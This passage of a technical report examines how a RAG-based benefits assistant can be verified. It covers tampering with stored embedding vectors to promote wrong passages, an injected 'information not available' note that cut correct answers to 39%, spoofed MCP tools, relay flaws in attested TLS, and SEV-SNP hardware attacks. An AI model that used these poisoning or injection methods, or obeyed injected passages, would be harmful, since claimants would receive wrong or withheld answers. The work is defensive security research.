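With tolerance τ, a stored vector may be up to arccos τ away from the honest one. If the margin is smaller than that, an attacker who controls the vectors can put a wrong passage first and still pass the check. The share of questions at risk is therefore

exposed(τ) = (number of questions with m(q) < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law.

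Suppose the caseworker's question is 30° from the savings passage and 35° from the passage about the other benefit, so the margin is 5°. At τ = 0.999, the check allows a deviation of 2.56°. The wrong passage could get no closer than 32.44°, so the savings passage would still rank first. At τ = 0.99, the check allows 8.11°, so the wrong passage could come as close as 26.89° and rank first instead.

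Even τ = 0.999 protects a 5° margin only if the attacker changes a single vector. An attacker who can alter the vectors of both passages has twice the allowance, 5.12°, which just exceeds the margin. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis assume a change to one vector, so the percentages they report are conservative in this respect.

In other respects the law overstates the danger. It counts a question as exposed if any wrong passage could come first, but an attacker who wants a particular passage to come first has a harder task. It also treats each question separately, and one altered index may not affect all the exposed questions at once. Finally, the percentages cover only questions that an untampered search gets right, which on the study's main dataset were 78% of answerable questions for one embedding model and 70% for the other.

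An operator can calculate the exposure from honest vectors and a log of past questions, without running an attack. On 300 questions, the law's predictions matched simulated attacks exactly. This match is a useful check on the software, but it isn't independent evidence for the law, which follows from the geometry.

### How much each tolerance concedes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis mainly used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested two embedding models, BGE-M3 with 3,648 questions and the much smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM) with 3,301. The median margin was 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for MiniLM. They also considered an attacker who knows which passage to target and has seen other questions about it, but doesn't know how the user will word the question.

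| Tolerance τ | Allowed angle | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM | Exposed if wording is unknown (BGE-M3 / MiniLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact match) | 0° | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% / 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% / 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% / 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% / 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% / 44.0% |

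A checker comparing 8-bit MiniLM vectors with 32-bit ones would need a tolerance of 0.904 to accept nearly all the honest 8-bit vectors. A check that loose gives almost no protection against an attacker who can guess the question.

At the other extreme, a tolerance of 0.04° covers only the rounding differences between 32-bit machines. Across SQuAD and four other collections, it exposed between 0 and 5.5% of questions. Many of these involved two copies of the same document, where swapping one for the other does no harm. Without the duplicates, it exposed at most 1.2% of questions in any collection.

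Benefits leaflets may be a harder case than Wikipedia. Several benefits probably have a savings limit, and the ministry may describe each limit in nearly the same words with a different amount. The margins would then be small for the questions that decide claims, so the office should measure its own margins before it sets a tolerance.

### Compressed indexes

Vector databases usually compress vectors to save memory, and a decompressed vector only approximates the original. An auditor who compares it with a freshly computed vector has to allow for this error as well. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis examined several common formats:

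- Half precision stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32.
- Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 levels (8 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits).
- Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook, a fixed list of typical pieces.
- Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

For each format, the tolerance was set just wide enough to accept every honest vector, and the margin law was then applied. The ranges cover five collections and both embedding models.

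| Format | Bits per number | Largest honest error | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| Scalar, 8-bit | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| Scalar, 4-bit | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

Product quantisation compresses 32-bit vectors to about a thirty-second of their size, which makes it attractive for large collections. Qiu and colleagues chose it for V3DB.

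Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether the exposure could be exploited by attacking an index of 57,638 financial documents. They built the index with FAISS, a widely used search library. They assumed the attacker could write to the stored vectors, and they targeted 60 questions chosen at random from those for which the search ranked the right document first. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the attacker's chosen document came first for 25% of the questions (95% confidence interval 16 to 37%).

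The margin law put the exposure of this index at 100%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the attack's success rate. Exposure depends on whether the nearest wrong document could overtake the right one, whereas the attack promoted documents that had ranked between 11th and 60th. The attack method was also fairly simple, so a better one might succeed more often. FAISS is not at fault, since it provides storage and search and isn't presented as an auditing tool.

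### What happened to the answers

A wrong passage ranked first may not change the answer, because the language model receives several passages and its answer may not rely on the bad one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore tested a complete assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, using the language model Qwen2.5-3B and 100 questions that the documents could answer. The attacker added an editorial note, assumed to have passed review, stating that the requested information was not in the collection. The conditions differed only in how far the note's vector could deviate from its text.

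| Check on the vectors | Note reached the prompt | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| τ = 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| τ = 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

At τ = 0.999, the attack barely affected the answers, even though the margin law classes about a quarter of questions as exposed at that setting for BGE-M3, the embedding model in this test. The note was about a different subject from the questions, so a change of 2.56° was rarely enough to bring it into the prompt. A tight tolerance therefore protects fairly well against a passage unrelated to the question, but less well against a closely related one, such as a paragraph about another benefit's savings limit.

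At τ = 0.904, most of the lost answers became refusals, which a caseworker would notice. The experiment didn't test a passage with a plausible but wrong limit, which might have produced wrong answers instead. The 0.904 threshold came from MiniLM, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the same angle to BGE-M3 without measuring what BGE-M3 would need. The drop to 39% shows what a tolerance of 25° permits, but a check calibrated for BGE-M3 might be stricter.

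Another test examined how the device handled 19 updates to its documents. The device rejected all 12 structural attacks, meaning updates that broke the rules on signatures, hashes, version order or who may change existing text. It made the expected decision in 17 of the 19 cases. Both mistakes came from a screen that compared the meaning of new text with that of existing text. The screen held back a harmless addition and mishandled a false one.

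That screen, which used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, did even worse in a separate test on changed facts. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful edit as more suspicious than a random harmless one, was 0.18, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The model tended to treat a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original, so the screen might well pass a sentence in which $16,000 had become $1,600. A simpler signal that flags near-duplicate edits scored 0.998, but an attacker can evade it by rewriting the whole sentence. Checking vectors would not help, because the false sentence's vector would match it perfectly.

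All these results come from two authors at securagen.ai, a company in Athens that funded the work and develops commercial software in this field. They published their code and data, including some failed experiments, so others can repeat the tests. The study covered only English documents, two embedding models, and one language model on one small computer. It didn't consider an attacker who changes text and vectors together. Such an attacker would have more freedom, since carefully worded text can turn up in searches even when its vector matches it.

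### Comparing codes instead of vectors

The simplest remedy is for the device to compute its own vectors from the approved text and search only those, so that the publisher's vectors in the package can't influence the search. This is practical when the collection is small or the computer is fast. At the speed Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured for BGE-M3 on an Apple laptop's processor, the benefits office could embed its 1,024 passages in a little over three minutes.

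Throwing the vectors away has a drawback, because nobody would learn that a publisher had sent bad ones. For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose a check that detects tampering and then removes its effect:

1. The checker computes the vector from the text.
2. It compresses the vector with a codebook from a trusted source.
3. It compares its own codes with the stored ones, entry by entry.
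4. It accepts a different code only if its own value lies so close to the boundary between two codes that rounding could have tipped it either way.
5. If the stored codes pass, the checker overwrites them with its own.

Compression ruins the tolerance check, but it helps here because rounding usually removes the tiny differences between machines. If a format rounds to whole numbers, 3.2000000 and 3.2000001 both become 3. Only a value very near a rounding boundary, such as 3.5, could round to 3 on one machine and 4 on another, and the checker can tell from its own calculation when this might happen. The final step also prevents a dishonest publisher from choosing the more useful code wherever two are acceptable.

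In tests on three platforms, requiring identical codes would have rejected about 9% of honest BGE-M3 vectors in the 8-bit format. With a narrow allowance for values near a boundary, the check accepted every honest vector in the samples and caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS experiment. Without the overwriting step, the publisher's remaining choices exposed at most 0.16% of questions on SQuAD. The allowance came from measurements on particular machines, so an operator would need to measure it again after changing the model, software or hardware.

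Most of the work in checking the index is embedding the documents again. An Apple laptop took 277 seconds to embed all 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM on its main processor, and 106 seconds on its GPU. On the Raspberry Pi, embedding and the language model share a processor, so checking eight passages a second slowed the model's writing by 23 to 31%.

A cheap accelerator chip removes most of that slowdown. In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) moved the embedding to a Hailo-8L chip attached to the Raspberry Pi, which cut the slowdown to 1.3%. Embedding 1,745 short passages took 3.4 seconds instead of 72.9.

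The chip also produced bit-identical vectors in repeated runs and at three batch sizes, which would allow exact comparison. Only one chip was tested, however, so a publisher can't yet assume that its own chip would match the customer's. The chip's vectors differ so much from 32-bit ones that a tolerance wide enough for both, about 38°, would expose essentially every question. At that tolerance, the assistant's share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%.

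Exact comparison may become possible on larger machines too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that fixes the order of additions in the linear layers, which account for much of a language model's arithmetic. In its tests, those layers gave identical results on three generations of GPU. If the same holds for complete embedding models, a publisher and a checker with different GPUs could compare vectors bit for bit.

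Checking codes still requires a trusted embedding model and codebook, and a correct record of which codes belong to which passage. Someone also has to protect the index after the check. In a graph index, the text alone does not determine the links between vectors, and a missing link could hide the savings passage even if every code were correct. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis leave graphs to future work.

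### Building the index inside attested code

The office could instead have its measured program build the index inside the TEE. The program would check each passage against the signed manifest, run it through the measured embedding model and assemble the index. It would then include a hash of the index in the attestation report, next to the manifest's root. No vectors would come from outside, so nobody would have to choose a tolerance.

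With this approach, the measured program would also create the links in a graph index and compute the vector for each question, two steps that checking codes doesn't cover. A tampered question vector could distort the search results as badly as a tampered passage vector, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis exclude attacks on questions, and Qiu and colleagues leave proof of the question vector's computation to other systems.

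*Confidential LLM Inference* measured a small slowdown for retrieval inside a TEE, so the slowdown here should also be modest, and after the first build the program would need to embed only new or revised passages. But the operator has to deliberately put the index inside the protected area. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting the model does not automatically protect the memory services around it.

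An attested build would show that a particular embedding model produced the index from the approved passages, but not that the model was a good one. If an intruder had replaced the model's weights before the build, the wrong model would have computed every vector, so the attestation report has to identify the weights as well. An index on the host's disk also needs the same protection as the corpus against tampering and replacement with an old copy.

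The evidence also depends entirely on the hardware. The office can avoid this weakness by recomputing the codes on a computer it controls, if it has access to the documents and the stored codes. For a corpus of 1,024 passages, the office could let the attested program build the index and then check the codes itself in a few minutes after each release. If the codes differed, it should investigate the cause, because widening the tolerance until they passed would recreate the original problem.

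## Tools, remote sources and the connection to the attested machine

Premise 5 requires tool results, such as the $210 a week from the ministry's rates service, to be authentic, and the attestation report to belong to the machine that answered the caseworker. Both depend on what a network connection can prove about the machine at the other end.

### What an encrypted connection proves

The assistant would normally reach the rates service over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". In an opening exchange called the handshake, the service presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides also agree on new secret keys, which they use to encrypt and authenticate everything they send afterwards. If someone on the network changed $210 to $120 in the reply, the authentication check would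 fail and the assistant would reject it.

TLS alone would therefore stop the altered reply in the office's fifth incident, as long as the connection ran from inside the TEE to the ministry server that supplies the rate. If the host ran the TLS software instead, it could change the rate after decrypting it. The ministry's certificate may also belong to a load balancer, a machine that decrypts incoming traffic and shares it out among the servers behind it. An intruder between the load balancer and those servers could still change the rate.

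TLS also gives no evidence about what software produced the reply. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) write in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that TLS establishes trust in the other side's network identifiers but not in the integrity of its software and hardware. If an intruder took over the ministry's server and changed the rate, the wrong rate would still arrive from the ministry's domain over a valid TLS connection.

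TLS also doesn't give the office lasting proof of what the ministry's service sent, because both ends share the keys and the office could have forged the record. A claimant who appealed would have only the office's word for it.

### Four possible additions

The ministry could sign each reply. A signature remains valid through any number of intermediaries, and an outsider can check it months later. It should cover the amount, the question, the date and a nonce from the assistant. Otherwise, someone could replay last year's rate or present the rate for another benefit as the one for housing support. An intruder who controls the service can probably use its signing key too, so the assistant could still receive a signed reply of $120.

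The ministry could also run the service in its own TEE. Before using a reply, the assistant's measured code would check the service's attestation report, which identifies the program that produced the rate. That program still reads its rates from a database, which needs the same protection as the office's corpus.

Signing a tool's description addresses a different problem, tampering with the short text that the language model uses to decide which tool to call and how to read the result. If someone changed that text to describe the $210 as a monthly amount, the model could misinform the claimant even though the tool worked correctly. A signature shows who published the description, but not that the tool behaves as described.

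When a website doesn't sign its responses, a third party can help prove what the site sent. In protocols such as TLSNotary, a notary holds a share of the connection's secret keys, so the user can't forge a reply alone. An attested assistant could produce similar evidence by opening the TLS connection inside its TEE and including a hash of the reply in its attestation report. An outsider would then have to trust the hardware and the measured code instead of a notary.

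### Published designs for tools and tool servers

Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server sends the assistant a list of its tools, and the assistant calls them by name. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) points out that MCP itself can't verify where a message came from or whether someone changed it on the way, so many developers add their own signatures or encrypted connections.

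Attackers can also exploit the tool list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes malicious servers that register a tool under a legitimate tool's name, or that show a harmless description and change it later. *ETDI* (2025) addresses similar attacks with tool definitions that build on OAuth, a standard for granting one service limited access to another.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP. An authority gives each server a signed, expiring certificate that lists the server's capabilities. Every message carries a timestamp, a nonce and an authentication tag, and the client rejects repeated nonces and messages more than 30 seconds old. If a server that once presented valid credentials later connects without them, the client warns the user. As with TLS, the tag cannot prove to a third party that a message is authentic.

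In Metere's design, each server publishes a signed document at a fixed web address. Before calling a tool, the assistant's software checks who signed the document, whether that signer may vouch for the server's claimed security level, and whether the document belongs to that address. It then allows only tools on a list the operator approved in advance. In one test, a language model produced 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused them all. The software accepts only exact names and valid signatures, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Other adversarial tests were more informative because they exposed a flaw in how an earlier version tied documents to addresses.

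Neither AttestMCP's certificate nor Metere's document contains a measurement of the server's software, so they show that someone approved the server but not what it is running. Metere acknowledges that an approved server could still misbehave within its permitted tools. Some servers, including Google's Gmail server, have no such document, and for those Metere's system relies on its own signed record of the server and the approved tools. Metere works for Enclawed, which distributes the software.

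*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that uses hardware attestation. Omega runs several AI agents in one SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100 GPU in confidential computing mode. A supervising program with higher privileges than the agents checks each tool call against a policy and records it in a log that reveals tampering. After each task, the user gets a report covering the agents' code, the models, the input, the policy and the result.

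With Omega, the benefits office could check that its assistant was allowed to call only the rates service, and could look up the call in the log. It would still have no evidence of how the ministry's computer arrived at $210, because Omega's trusted components don't include external services. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes its check.

The list of permitted tools also needs protection. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent with valid hardware attestation can still silently acquire new tools, and proposes putting a hash of the agent's skills list in the agent's certificate. The office could do something similar by including its list of tools in the measured configuration, so that nobody could add a tool without changing the measurement.

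### Permitted addresses

A rule that allows connections only to registered addresses, like the one in MITRE's draft framework, checks where a connection goes but not what the reply contains. A wrong rate from the ministry's own database would pass, and so would a genuine reply containing hidden instructions for the language model. The rule would still make it harder for a corrupted program to send claimants' details to an unregistered address.

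Spina and colleagues add that their connection monitor can't detect someone altering traffic between the TEE and the remote service, so the rule needs TLS alongside it.

A signature on the reply has a similar limit. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) notes that such signatures can prove where data came from, but not that an AI system can safely interpret it. The office could add a plausibility check, such as holding any rate that differs from last month's by more than 10% until a person confirms it. This would catch the drop from $210 to $120, but not one from $210 to $200.

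### Tying the report to the caseworker's connection

The office wants to know that the caseworker's own connection ends inside the attested machine, which TLS alone doesn't show. A nonce doesn't show it either, because a dishonest operator could forward the nonce to a protected machine while answering the caseworker from an unprotected server.

The usual defence is to link the report to the connection's keys. The protected machine generates a TLS key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the report's free field. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computing on confidential data, used this value:

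report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two items before hashing them. The caseworker's program recomputes the hash from the public key it receives over the connection. If the values match, the report came from a machine that had that key. The operator's unprotected server can't complete the handshake without the private key, which should never leave the TEE.

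### Seven binding methods that failed

A research group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested what happens if that private key leaks. They used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, was accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) also describe the results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

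Researchers examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to a TLS connection during the handshake. The methods use four values, alone or in combination: the random number that the client sends in any TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, a value computed early in the handshake, and the server's public key. None of the seven prevents a relay attack, in which a client accepts a report from one machine while connected to another.

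The underlying weakness is that none of the methods ties the report to a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when such a secret exists and the report could include a value derived from it. An attacker in the middle would have separate connections to the client and the protected machine, each with its own secret, so the machine's report wouldn't match the client's connection.

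Press coverage has blurred diversion attacks and relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the flaw mainly as diversion, which silently redirects a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine. Sardar and colleagues analysed diversion separately, in a companion paper. Their result about seven methods concerns relay attacks, and they assume in their model that diversion has already been fixed. Either attack could send a claimant's details to the wrong machine.

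The relay flaw in Cocos AI became CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), it affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The entry listed no known exploitation in late March 2026. By September, the products that the researchers had named stood as follows:

| Product | Response or status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Its developers published an advisory in March and accepted the finding. |
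| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | The company published an advisory in July, but the researchers still considered the product vulnerable in September. |
| Privasys's attested TLS software | The company published advisories in September and moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's trial implementation | Its maintainers archived it in July. |
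| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | The researchers still considered it vulnerable in September. |

The draft lists 14 published security notices, but there are fewer separate relay flaws than that. Three of the notices describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and the most severe of the 14 concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images rather than a relay flaw.

### How serious the relay flaw is

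In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina respond for Cocos AI. They accept that their system didn't tie the attestation report to the connection's shared secret, but stress that an attacker must both control the network path and obtain the private key from inside the TEE. They argue that the protocol is secure if the key stays in the TEE. They plan to add a stronger binding within the handshake and to look into attestation after the handshake.

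Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* similarly argues for replacing one way of binding reports to connections, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the distinction is fair because the attack doesn't forge a hardware report or change the measured program.

An attacker who can read and change all of a TEE's memory has defeated the TEE, but a key can also leak by itself. Sardar and colleagues give the example of poor random numbers, which can make a key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw (CVE-2025-62626) in which an instruction could return insufficiently random values and still report success. The researchers don't claim that this exposed any attested connection. If a key did leak by itself, tying the report to the connection's secret would limit the damage, but the seven methods would not.

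MITRE's draft framework partly relies on the older assumption. Spina and colleagues consider it sound to put the TLS public key in the report, because only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake. They also require suppliers to disclose how they protect the private key and whether attestation happens during or after the handshake. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the key with a Secure VM Service Module, a small program that runs at a higher privilege level than the virtual machine's operating system. This would help against an intruder who controls the operating system, but not against an attack that reaches the more privileged level.

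The benefits office should prefer a supplier that attests after the handshake and uses the connection's shared secret. It should also ask the supplier whether the flaw is present in the version the office would use, because an ordinary audit may not find such flaws. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack.

### The unfinished standard

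The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group met in Montreal in November 2025 (IETF, *SEAT*, 2025). Its charter, quoted in an IETF announcement, allows extensions to TLS but no changes to the protocol's existing messages. The charter also calls for fresh evidence on each connection and for researchers to analyse the design while the group writes it.

The group's participants disagree about when attestation should happen. IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) compares the options and collects participants' opinions to help build consensus. One draft that the researchers had shown to be vulnerable was withdrawn in July 2026. A related proposal, Sheffer (2026), *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, was still active in August. It attests during the handshake and can do so again later. Sardar and colleagues reply that attestation during the handshake remains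 open to relay attacks, and that the later attestation, if it works, makes the earlier one unnecessary. Early attestation lets a client reject a bad machine before sending any data, but with later attestation a client can get the same protection by waiting for a valid report before it sends anything private.

Even a perfect standard wouldn't help if the encrypted connection ended outside the TEE. A load balancer that decrypts traffic breaks the link between the caseworker and the TEE, because the caseworker's program sees the load balancer's key instead of the TEE's. Spina and colleagues warn that this affects most real deployments. They recommend a simpler load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it. Otherwise, the caseworker's program and the TEE can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and tie the attestation report to that channel.

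A client that resumes a TLS connection may also rely on an old report, because resumption lets it skip part of the handshake. The office could turn resumption off or demand a new report each time.

### Chains of attested services

An answer may depend on a chain of services. Suppose the assistant calls the rates service, which calls a separate calculator, which reads a database. The caseworker's program connects only to the assistant, so it can directly check only the assistant's machine.

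It can learn about the others indirectly if each service checks the next. The assistant's measured code would contain the ministry's reference value for the rates service and refuse replies from anything else. The rates service's code would contain a similar rule for the calculator. Someone who knew what all this code did could infer from the assistant's report that every later service had passed its check. Tinfoil's router does this for a chain with one further link.

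Many designs don't extend that far. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and instructions before the agent runs, but it doesn't recheck agents that the request later reaches in another office or organisation. It also tests its checks in a simulation, without signed hardware reports. Omega avoids part of the problem by keeping cooperating agents in one virtual machine, so a single report can cover them all. However, a ministry is unlikely to move its rates service into the benefits office's machine.

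Different organisations may also use different hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system in which Intel and AMD TEEs verify each other and keep their attestation records on a blockchain. Anyone relying on this arrangement must trust both chip makers. *AI Identity* adds that when one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies need matching audit records of what they agreed. Without them, an investigator might not be able to tell which company introduced a wrong rate.

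Several parties therefore have to share the checks. The caseworker's program can verify the assistant's report and its link to the connection. The office's technical staff, or an auditor they trust, must confirm that the assistant's code checks the rates service. The ministry must publish reference values for its own software and check the calculator and database behind it. The caseworker can't do any of this personally, and Spina and colleagues expect end users to see little more than the hardware check and perhaps a summary of the machine's current status.

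A failure far down the chain may also take time to reach the assistant. If the database fails its check, the calculator's measurement doesn't change, so the calculator must either stop answering or pass the failure on. If each service checks the next once a minute and includes the result in its status, the failure could take up to three minutes to reach the assistant. For a decision that would stop a family's payments, the office could require a fresh check of the whole chain before the assistant answers.

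## Attacks on attestation by the host's own software

In the benefits office's sixth incident, an attacker used a stolen signing key to forge a perfect report for an unprotected server. Premise 6 rules this out by assuming that the hardware's signature can be trusted. Administrators at the cloud company that owns the server are best placed to break that premise, because they can replace the hypervisor, and often the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server, also called UEFI), without opening the case. AMD designed SEV-SNP and Intel designed TDX to withstand attacks by these administrators, so an attack that needs only their usual access defeats the technology's main purpose. Someone who opens the server has more options, such as the memory-bus device described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

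### Reading, changing and forging

A successful attack may let the host read protected data, change it, or obtain a valid report for software that the machine isn't running.

Attackers often read data through a side channel, a by-product of a computation that reveals something about the data involved, such as how long a step takes, how much power it uses or what it leaves in a shared cache. The program still produces the right result. In the PowerHooK attack on AMD machines, researchers used power readings to recover parts of an encryption key. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and that on SEV-SNP the technique depends on access to the processor's power-measuring interface.

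If the host read the office's leaflets in this way, the savings limit in the prompt would still be $16,000 and the answer would be just as sound. A leaked key is more dangerous. The holder of the report-signing key can forge reports, and the holder of the assistant's private TLS key can impersonate the assistant. Less obviously, the holder of the key that protects the assistant's disk can alter the stored data and give it a valid authentication tag. The signed manifest would still expose an altered passage, because the private key that signs it never enters the machine. An altered search index might go unnoticed if only the disk key protected it.

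An attacker who can change memory doesn't need keys. The host could wait until the program had checked the savings passage against the manifest, then change its $16,000 to $1,600. The attestation report would still describe the launch correctly, so strictly speaking premise 2 would fail, not premise 6. But the office relies on the same hardware for both premises and would see no difference.

### Earlier breaks of SGX and SEV-SNP

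Foreshadow, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published in 2018, let an attacker read the contents of SGX enclaves, including the key that Intel's quoting enclave used to sign reports. Those signatures did not identify the chip that made them, so an attacker could use the key from one compromised machine to forge reports for any other. Intel released microcode (low-level instructions that a processor loads when it starts) and renewed the keys. Foreshadow is still relevant to TDX, which also relies on a quoting enclave to sign its reports.

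The CacheWarp attack, published in 2023, changed data. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, used it to take control of programs inside SEV-SNP virtual machines and gain higher privileges there.

Two other serious flaws in AMD's protection became public in 2025. Google found that someone with administrator rights on the physical machine could compromise the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* dates the announcement to February and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. In October, a team at ETH Zurich published *RMPocalypse* (2025), an attack on every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP. The attack corrupted the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the researchers concluded that it compromised all of SEV-SNP's guarantees.

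### Six attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026

StackWarp, an attack CISPA researchers published in January, corrupts a value that a running program uses to track its place in memory. This was enough to recover a private key from a single faulty signature, get past password checks and run code in the virtual machine's kernel. An intruder with that much control could remove the savings passage from the prompt, as in the office's second incident.

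The attack depends on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leaving hyperthreading on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. In CISPA's press release on the attack (2026), Zhang advises operators to install AMD's updates and plan to turn hyperthreading off temporarily for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

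Four of the year's attacks, all from ETH Zurich, exploit the Infinity Fabric, which carries data and settings between the parts of an AMD processor. Each misconfigures the fabric so that the AMD Secure Processor works with wrong data or sends its own data to the wrong place.

In the first attack, *Fabricked* (April), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation with debugging off. The host could then read and write all of the machine's memory. The attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average in 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect it. In another test, they started a modified system and obtained, every time, a signed report with the original system's measurement.

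*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) achieved the same two results in May without changing the BIOS. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), presented at a security conference in August, reports full read and write access to an attested virtual machine, again with complete reliability and without requiring any particular program to be running inside it.

The Mior attack gave the host control of a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts and produced false reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). It worked even when an optional AMD feature stopped the hypervisor from reading memory in its encrypted form. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, but the host must also control a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, which many AI servers already have.

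Skyfall, published the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can use it to recover sensitive data from inside the processor. The team extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine after modifying its kernel to pause at a convenient moment. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't need this modification. Skyfall couldn't change the office's savings limit directly, but a stolen disk key might let the host alter a stored index.

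Most of the severity scores and repair dates for these attacks come from AMD's advisories: *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* for StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) for Fabricked, and a May 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) for BreakFAST. In the table, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD processors, and scores are out of 10 on the current version of the industry's scale.

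| Attack | Access needed | What the host gained | Processors affected | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January (CVE-2025-29943) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Changing: control of programs and the kernel. Reading: a private key | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Score 4.6. Microcode from July 2025 |
| Fabricked, April (CVE-2025-54510) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading, changing and forging | Shown on Zen 5. AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and 4 | Score 5.9. Firmware in November and December 2025 |
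| BreakFAST, May (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | Hypervisor | Reading, changing and forging | Shown on Zen 4 and 5. AMD lists one of the two flaws for Zen 3 | Scores 5.9 and 8.5. Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Staleus, August (CVE-2025-54509) | Hypervisor | Reading and changing | Shown on Zen 4 and 5 | Accepted the flaw as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior, November | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Reading, changing and forging | Shown on Zen 5. The researchers think Zen 3 and 4 may be affected | Secure Processor firmware in August 2026. Platform firmware planned for December |
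| Skyfall, November (CVE-2026-40671) | Hypervisor | Reading | EPYC server processors | Microcode in August 2026. Platform firmware planned for November |

The scores look low for attacks that defeat the whole protection, partly because the scale lowers a score when the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server, whose administrator could read everything anyway, but it is misleading for a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to keep the administrator out. AMD also scored Fabricked as harming integrity but not secrecy, while Schlüter and colleagues report that the host could read memory as well. The office should judge an attack by what it achieves and use the score only as a rough guide.

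All six were laboratory demonstrations. Fabricked used a motherboard that accepts a modified BIOS and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud, partly because a mistake could have permanently disabled a rented machine. A cloud company's customers usually can't replace the BIOS on its machines, but the company can, and large providers often design their own motherboards. The need for a modified BIOS therefore protects the office more from other customers than from the cloud company.

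### Published flaws in TDX

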